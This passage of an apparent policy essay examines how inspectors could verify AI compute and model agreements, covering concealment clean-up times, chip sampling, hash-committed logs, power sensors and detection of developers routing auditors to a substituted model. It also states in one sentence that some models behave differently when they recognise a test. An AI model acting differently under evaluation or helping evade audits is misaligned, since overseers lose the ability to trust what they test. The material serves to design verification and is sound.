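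### How fast a developer could clean up

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100 chips in one hall and a model with a trillion weights. Each server holds eight chips, and a crew can remove one server every ten minutes. The table gives rough clean-up times.

| What the developer wants to hide | What it does | Clean-up time | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power supply | Dismantles it | Weeks or months | Foundations, the electricity company's records |
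| All 10,000 chips | Drives them away | Nine days | Empty racks, cables, cooling pipes |
| A separate group of 24 chips | Loads three servers into a van | Half an hour | Very little |
| The model's weights | Copies them elsewhere and deletes them | Three minutes | Copies |
| A log of what the chips did | Deletes or edits it | Seconds | Any copy held outside the company |
| The model that auditors are testing | Sends their requests to a different model | Under a second, once set up | Differences in the answers |

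The weights take up about two terabytes, and the copying time assumes a fast connection of 100 gigabits a second.

With 24 hours' warning, the crew could remove 144 servers, but inspectors would still find almost 9,000 chips. The same warning would be more than enough time for everything in the table's last four rows. Inspectors watching the gate could stop the van, but the model weights could still be transferred out over a network cable.

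### Counting chips

Late site designation works for chips much as it did for missiles, provided that a country has enough data centres that it can't be sure which one inspectors will choose. Inspectors can also choose which chips to check after they arrive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries register the chips in each data centre and that inspectors check whether a random sample of them is still there. If an operator has secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 chips elsewhere, inspectors who check 60 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

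With a week's notice, the operator could bring the 500 chips back. It could also borrow replacements from another data centre, but inspectors could catch this by comparing each chip's serial number with the register. The paper recommends cameras and controls at the perimeter if inspections are too infrequent to stop chips from being moved and used between visits. Scher and colleagues' draft would also require 14 days' notice of any transfer, so a truck carrying chips without that notice would alone be evidence of a violation. Movement restrictions on missile launchers worked the same way, making a launcher on the road evidence of a violation.

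Secret data centres are a bigger problem, because inspectors must first learn where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that investigators could find a hidden site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, but cautions that this figure comes from a single analysis and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more cautious estimate, that a search may work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips.

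Much smaller sites could break the draft treaty's rules. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, and they estimate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to do 10²². At that rate, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the limit in about 11 days. An inspector who arrived after that might find the chips idle and the model weights gone.

The chips would still prove a violation, because the draft bans undeclared groups of that size. Banning secret data centres therefore means inspectors can look for chips, which take hours or days to move, whereas they would have to look for a file if only secret training were banned.

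### Fixing the records before anyone asks for them

A freeze on digital records comes too late if it begins only after inspectors announce themselves. New START gave a base one hour to impose the treaty's restrictions, and a developer could delete years of logs in that time. The duty to preserve records therefore has to apply at all times, and outsiders need a way to check whether the developer has complied.

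Auditors can detect changes to a developer's records by using a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Suppose a developer sends its auditors a hash of each day's logs at midnight. When the auditors visit three months later, they can check every file against its hash. If an employee has since deleted an embarrassing test result, that day's file will no longer match.

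The hashes work like the IAEA's mailbox declarations, because the developer commits to a record before it knows what auditors will examine. A month's notice would then help a developer edit old logs no more than an hour's notice would. The developer could still destroy a file and blame a technical fault, so the rules would have to treat a missing file as a violation unless the developer could explain it convincingly.

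Hashes could also help in the Illinois audits. An auditor who is not allowed to copy a document, like the UNSCOM inspectors who found the Air Force document in 1998, could keep a hash of it instead. The hash would reveal no trade secrets, but the auditor could later use it to show whether a document the developer produced was the same one. The law's audit clause does not require developers to let auditors keep hashes, or to give anyone hashes beforehand.

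*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends the idea from logs to the calculations themselves, for companies that pay an AI provider to adapt or run a model and want to check the work. The provider records the work in blocks, and the client later verifies a random sample of them. The chance of detection follows the formula for random IAEA visits, with tampered blocks in place of weeks. A client that checks 5 percent of the blocks has a 64 percent chance of catching a provider that tampered with 20 of them, but only a 5 percent chance if it tampered with one. The paper suggests checking the most important stages more heavily, which works as long as the provider does not know which stages the client cares about.

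A hash cannot show that a record was true or complete when the developer made it. A developer could train a model in secret and never log the work. To catch this, auditors need measurements taken before the visit that do not depend on the developer's own account.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting such measurements with sensors that measure power use and devices that tap the data passing between chips. Suppose the hall with 10,000 chips uses full power for 30 days, but its logs account for only 80 percent of the work that the chips could have done. The missing 20 percent equals 2,000 chips working for a month, enough for a training run five times Scher and colleagues' limit. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as inefficient software, but it cannot change how much electricity the hall has already used.

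*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. This avoids having to trust the chips or install a device on every server. But traffic records can be only part of the evidence, because a long calculation may send very little data outside while it runs.

Like the monitors proposed for enrichment plants, these devices need no notice period, but they are mostly unproven. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the devices and the security features in chips until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and staff interviews are available sooner, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

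### Is the tested model the one people use?

A base commander could not swap one missile for another while inspectors watched, but an AI developer can do something similar by sending auditors' requests to a more cautious model than the one its customers use. Even if the weights are the same, the developer can change the model's instructions, the filters on its answers, or the rules for which model handles a request. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that such rules may differ between users or times of day.

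Auditors could check whether customers are using the tested model by comparing its hash with that of the model on a randomly chosen server that handles customers. They would need access to the server and a trustworthy way to calculate the hash there. The hashes would have to cover the instructions, filters and routing rules as well as the weights. Without access to the server, auditors have to judge from the model's answers.

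Researchers have recently tested ways to do this, mainly to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly supply a cheaper one. If a provider swaps the model for only 5 percent of requests, auditors who send 100 requests have a 99 percent chance of reaching the substitute at least once, but they may still not notice it. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes this partial substitution as the hard case, because most of the answers come from the advertised model.

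Honest companies also run the same model in different ways. They may use a different number format to save computing time, which can slightly change the answers. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests either flag honest companies for permitted changes or miss substitute models derived from the advertised one.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) advises auditors who compare a model's answers with those of a trusted copy to collect both sets in the same minute, and to start again if the provider updates the model during the audit. A trusted copy is easy to find when a reseller offers another company's model, but harder to find when the developer itself is under suspicion, unless the developer deposited one before the audit.

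A developer also has many models, including research versions, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. It could carefully prepare one and offer it for testing. Auditors could follow New START and demand a list of all the developer's models, with a hash of each, before choosing which to test. The list would not reveal a model the developer had left off, which is one reason to measure how much computation the chips have done.

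Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so auditors may have to disguise their tests from the model as well as from its developer.

### Keeping the auditors' plans secret

Surprise about the choice of model is useless if the developer can tell which requests come from auditors. If the 100 requests in the earlier example come from an account in the auditors' name, a dishonest provider can answer all of them with the right model, and sending another thousand would not help. Regular fare dodgers in Munich benefited similarly from recognising the ticket inspectors. Auditors can use ordinary customer accounts, but their questions may still reveal who they are. *Contagious Fingerprints* notes that special test questions are good at exposing a disguised substitute but also recognisable, and advises auditors to keep their scoring method private.

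A developer usually runs the computers that its auditors use, so it could watch them more closely than Iraqi escorts watched UNSCOM's inspectors. The EU regulation lets the Commission order a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access to a model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. The developer will still know that an evaluation is under way and why, but it should not be able to see what the evaluators ask.

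Measures that protect a developer's secrets can also give it advance knowledge of what auditors are looking for. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the tests. To prevent theft, it also suggests giving auditors monitored company devices or having them work at the company's offices. If the company can see which files auditors open on such a device, it can work out what they suspect and prepare answers. An independent third party could hold the monitoring records instead, and release them only if someone suspects a leak.

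UNSCOM's targets could leak because inspectors had chosen them days ahead. AI auditors can avoid some of this risk by drawing the sample of servers, models or log files at random on the spot, so that no list exists beforehand. They cannot do this when following up a specific suspicion, which is when a leak would do the most damage.

### Why developers want notice

Developers have good reasons for refusing to let strangers into a data centre with almost no notice. A thief who copied a leading model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading companies. A rule requiring guards to admit anyone with an inspector's badge would give other thieves a new way in. Export controls may also bar foreign inspectors from seeing some information.

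Auditors who work for several rival developers could carry trade secrets from one to another, even by accident. The American order provides for the protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends limiting data centre inspections to the largest clusters and designing the inspections so that they do not compromise trade secrets.

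Audits can also disrupt customers' work. A data centre may be running software for hospitals and banks, and inspectors cannot unplug a server to examine it without interrupting someone's service. A freeze on changes could be worse, because engineers who discovered a security flaw on the first day of a two-week audit would have to leave it open until the audit ended.

The need to maintain service is a strong argument against freezing a model during an audit, but a weak one against unannounced audits. A model, unlike a missile base, can be copied exactly, so a developer can give the auditors a copy and keep updating the original. The auditors would then have a fixed version to test, and the developer would only have to record each later change.

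Security and secrecy justify careful preparation, but developers can do most of it long before a visit. A developer could approve a pool of auditors in advance, as the INF governments did with inspectors. It could also set aside a secure room and agree which equipment the auditors may bring. Scher and colleagues propose approved lists of inspectors for the same purpose.

Managed access could then protect any remaining secrets during the audit. Owners of uranium enrichment plants guard their centrifuge designs closely, yet they admit IAEA inspectors within two hours. There are early signs that software can provide similar protection for AI. OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations that protected the developer's model from the evaluators and the evaluators' tests from the developer. So far they have tried this only with small systems that no customers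 use.
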